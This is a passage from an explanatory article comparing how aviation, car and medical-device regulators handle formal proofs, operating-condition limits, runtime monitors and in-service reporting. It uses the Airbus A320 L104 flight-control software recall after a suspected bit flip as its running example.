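Engineers can include flipped bits in a proof by adding a disturbance that can corrupt any one of the three copies between comparisons, and proving that the program still recovers the right value. The proof assumes that two copies never go wrong between one comparison and the next. Suppose each copy goes wrong once in 1,000 hours, independently of the others, and the program compares them every second. Two copies will go wrong in the same second about once in 1.2 billion hours. That just meets the usual target for airliners, which is less than one catastrophic failure of a given kind in a billion flying hours. If the program compares the copies only once a minute, two will go wrong in the same minute about once in 20 million hours. The real rate would be higher in both cases if a single particle could damage two copies.

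Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that its software lacked enough protection of its own. This fits Airbus's finding that going back to the previous version removes the risk, as reported in Aviation Week's *EASA orders immediate Airbus A320 flight control software changes*.

It is also unclear who is responsible for the software. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin writes that Thales, which makes the ELAC, reportedly told Reuters it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question. If that is right, the function's developers relied on another company's hardware, and someone had to check that the hardware's protections covered the new data.

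The industry had foreseen flipped bits. Daniels cites 2018 EASA guidance and a 2011 supporting document for DO-178C that lists more than two dozen protections. If his guess is right, the rules covered the hazard, but the developers did not fully apply them to a new function.

### Operational design domains

If the radiation was normal, the JetBlue aircraft was flying in conditions that any list of permitted conditions would have included. Regulators rely on such lists, called operational design domains, for machine learning. Carmakers first used them to state where and when an automated car may drive, for example on motorways, in daylight and without snow. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes EASA's version, which covers the conditions in which a machine-learning component is designed to work. EASA set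 this out in a concept paper on machine learning and published a first proposal for formal rules in November 2025. Developers are expected to define the domain, train the component on data that represent it, and monitor whether the aircraft is still inside it.

For functions too complex to verify, the standard ASTM F3269 describes runtime assurance of the kind tested on the VISTA. The developer has to justify the monitor, the switch and the fallback.

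Nobody can list conditions they have not thought of. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers usually choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions. If they could write down everything that makes a runway recognizable, they would not need to train a network on photographs.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, try to derive the domain from recorded operation instead. Each recorded condition gives nearby conditions a score, which is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The scores combine as:

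total score = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

For example, if two recorded flights give a new condition scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition is inside the domain if its total reaches a threshold, which the researchers set using held-back recordings. If a condition that engineers have marked as out of bounds scores too high, the program narrows the influence of nearby recordings.

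The team tested this on 622,110 states from a preliminary version of ACAS X's vertical advice, for which they already knew the intended domain. With a threshold meant to exclude at most 10% of valid recordings, more than 99% of the conditions the method accepted were inside the intended domain. But it accepted only 59% of the test conditions inside that domain, and 46% for horizontal advice, because the recordings didn't cover large parts of the domain. An aircraft that followed these limits would often switch to its fallback when nothing was wrong.

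The method helps with unfamiliar combinations. A list might allow altitudes up to 40,000 feet and speeds down to 150 knots even though nobody has flown at both together. The method would give that combination low scores even if no engineer had thought about it. However, Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their domain shows where data are plentiful, not where operation is safe. It can include dangerous conditions if they appear in the recordings. The method also cannot use a quantity that nobody recorded. Thousands of uneventful flights at 35,000 feet would have placed the JetBlue flight well inside the domain.

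Dario and colleagues recommend combining several monitors. For a system that finds the runway in camera images, one monitor could check that the weather is within the domain, and another could flag images unlike the training data. Because a network can also fail on familiar images, a third could check for signs of network failure, such as a sudden jump in the runway's reported position.

### Cars: looking for unknown hazards

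ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a coding error. It recommends formal verification for software at its two highest safety levels but does not require it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a car with no fault, such as one whose camera fails to distinguish a white lorry from the sky.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, using simulation, test drives and experience from cars already in use. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

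If test cars drive a million kilometres without meeting a new hazardous scenario, the developers can be 95% confident that such scenarios occur less than about three times per million kilometres, assuming they turn up at random. A fleet that drives 100 million kilometres a year could still meet up to 300 of them. The estimate applies only to driving that resembles the tests, so developers would learn little about Norwegian winters from a million kilometres in Arizona.

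UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a product is safe, with evidence for each claim. The evidence can include a proof, but the manufacturer must defend the proof's assumptions to an independent assessor. The standard also requires measurements of whether the claims remain true in service. For example, a claim that staff answer a Waymo car within a minute would need a record of actual waiting times.

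United Nations rules carry more legal weight because countries that apply them use them to approve vehicles for sale. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways. When the car is about to leave its permitted conditions, it must ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it must bring itself to a stop, normally after at least ten seconds. A broader draft regulation would cover cars that need no driver. A UN working party approved it in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's forum for vehicle regulations for a vote in June. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case, pass audits and tests, and report on their cars in service, but not to provide a formal proof.

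### Medical devices: trials, change plans and reports

In 2019 the FDA created a category for interoperable insulin controllers, which work with approved pumps and glucose sensors from different manufacturers. A controller's manufacturer must provide clinical data, specify which devices it can work with, and show that treatment stays safe when the connection between the devices fails. An insulin pump has no safe off state, so a controller that simply stopped would not necessarily meet this last requirement. The manufacturers must also agree who will investigate complaints and report harm, which matters when a patient cannot tell whether the sensor, the controller or the pump was at fault.

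The FDA does not require a proof of the control algorithm. For infusion pumps, its guidance recommends a safety case, in which a proof could serve as evidence. The main record of assumptions is the risk-management file. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical-device risks, the manufacturer lists foreseeable hazards, estimates their risks and records what it has done about them. It must then keep checking the file against information from devices in use.

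A manufacturer generally needs new FDA clearance if a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For some changes, it can instead ask the FDA to approve a plan in advance that describes the intended changes, the tests each one must pass and the possible effects. With such a plan, the manufacturer could retrain a glucose-forecasting model on new data within set limits. But if patient reports showed that the forecast failed during exercise, a fix that needed a new heart-rate sensor would probably fall outside the plan.

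Manufacturers must normally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it recurred. The deadline is five working days if they need to act urgently to prevent serious harm. Many sensor faults that a proof leaves out reach the manufacturer through these reports.

### The three sectors compared

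| | Aircraft | Cars | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is proof required? | No, but DO-333 lets it replace some tests | No, but ISO 26262 recommends it for some software, and a safety case can include it | No, but manufacturers can submit it as evidence |
| How must companies record assumptions? | They justify each assumption of a proof under DO-333, and those behind the requirements under ARP4754 | In the safety case and the analysis of hazardous scenarios | In the risk-management file and the specifications for connected devices |
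| What must happen outside the intended conditions? | For machine learning, a monitor detects it; under F3269, a fallback takes over | The car hands over to a driver or brings itself to a safe stop | An insulin controller keeps treatment safe when a connection fails; labels warn against other uses |
| How do surprises in service lead to changes? | Incident investigations and compulsory airworthiness directives | Monitoring in service, a revised safety case and recalls | Reports to the FDA, an updated risk file and recalls |

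A proof has the clearest value in aviation, because a company knows which tests the proof can replace and what the company has to justify. If anyone had submitted a proof of L104, DO-333 would also have been the most direct way to expose the assumption that memory was intact. ISO 21448 deals most openly with unforeseen conditions, but it lets manufacturers decide how much searching for them is enough. That gives manufacturers a reason to stop early, so an independent assessor matters more for cars than one would expect from the standard's wording. The medical rules depend heavily on reports filed after a patient has been harmed or has narrowly escaped harm.

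Aviation also reacted quickly. The order to replace L104 came 29 days after the JetBlue incident, and Airbus allowed three hours of work per aircraft. But the directive changes only which software an airline may install. It does not state what developers must prove or demonstrate about how a future version handles corrupted data. The developers themselves have to add a flipped bit to the conditions the new function must withstand, and check every place where the function stores a number.
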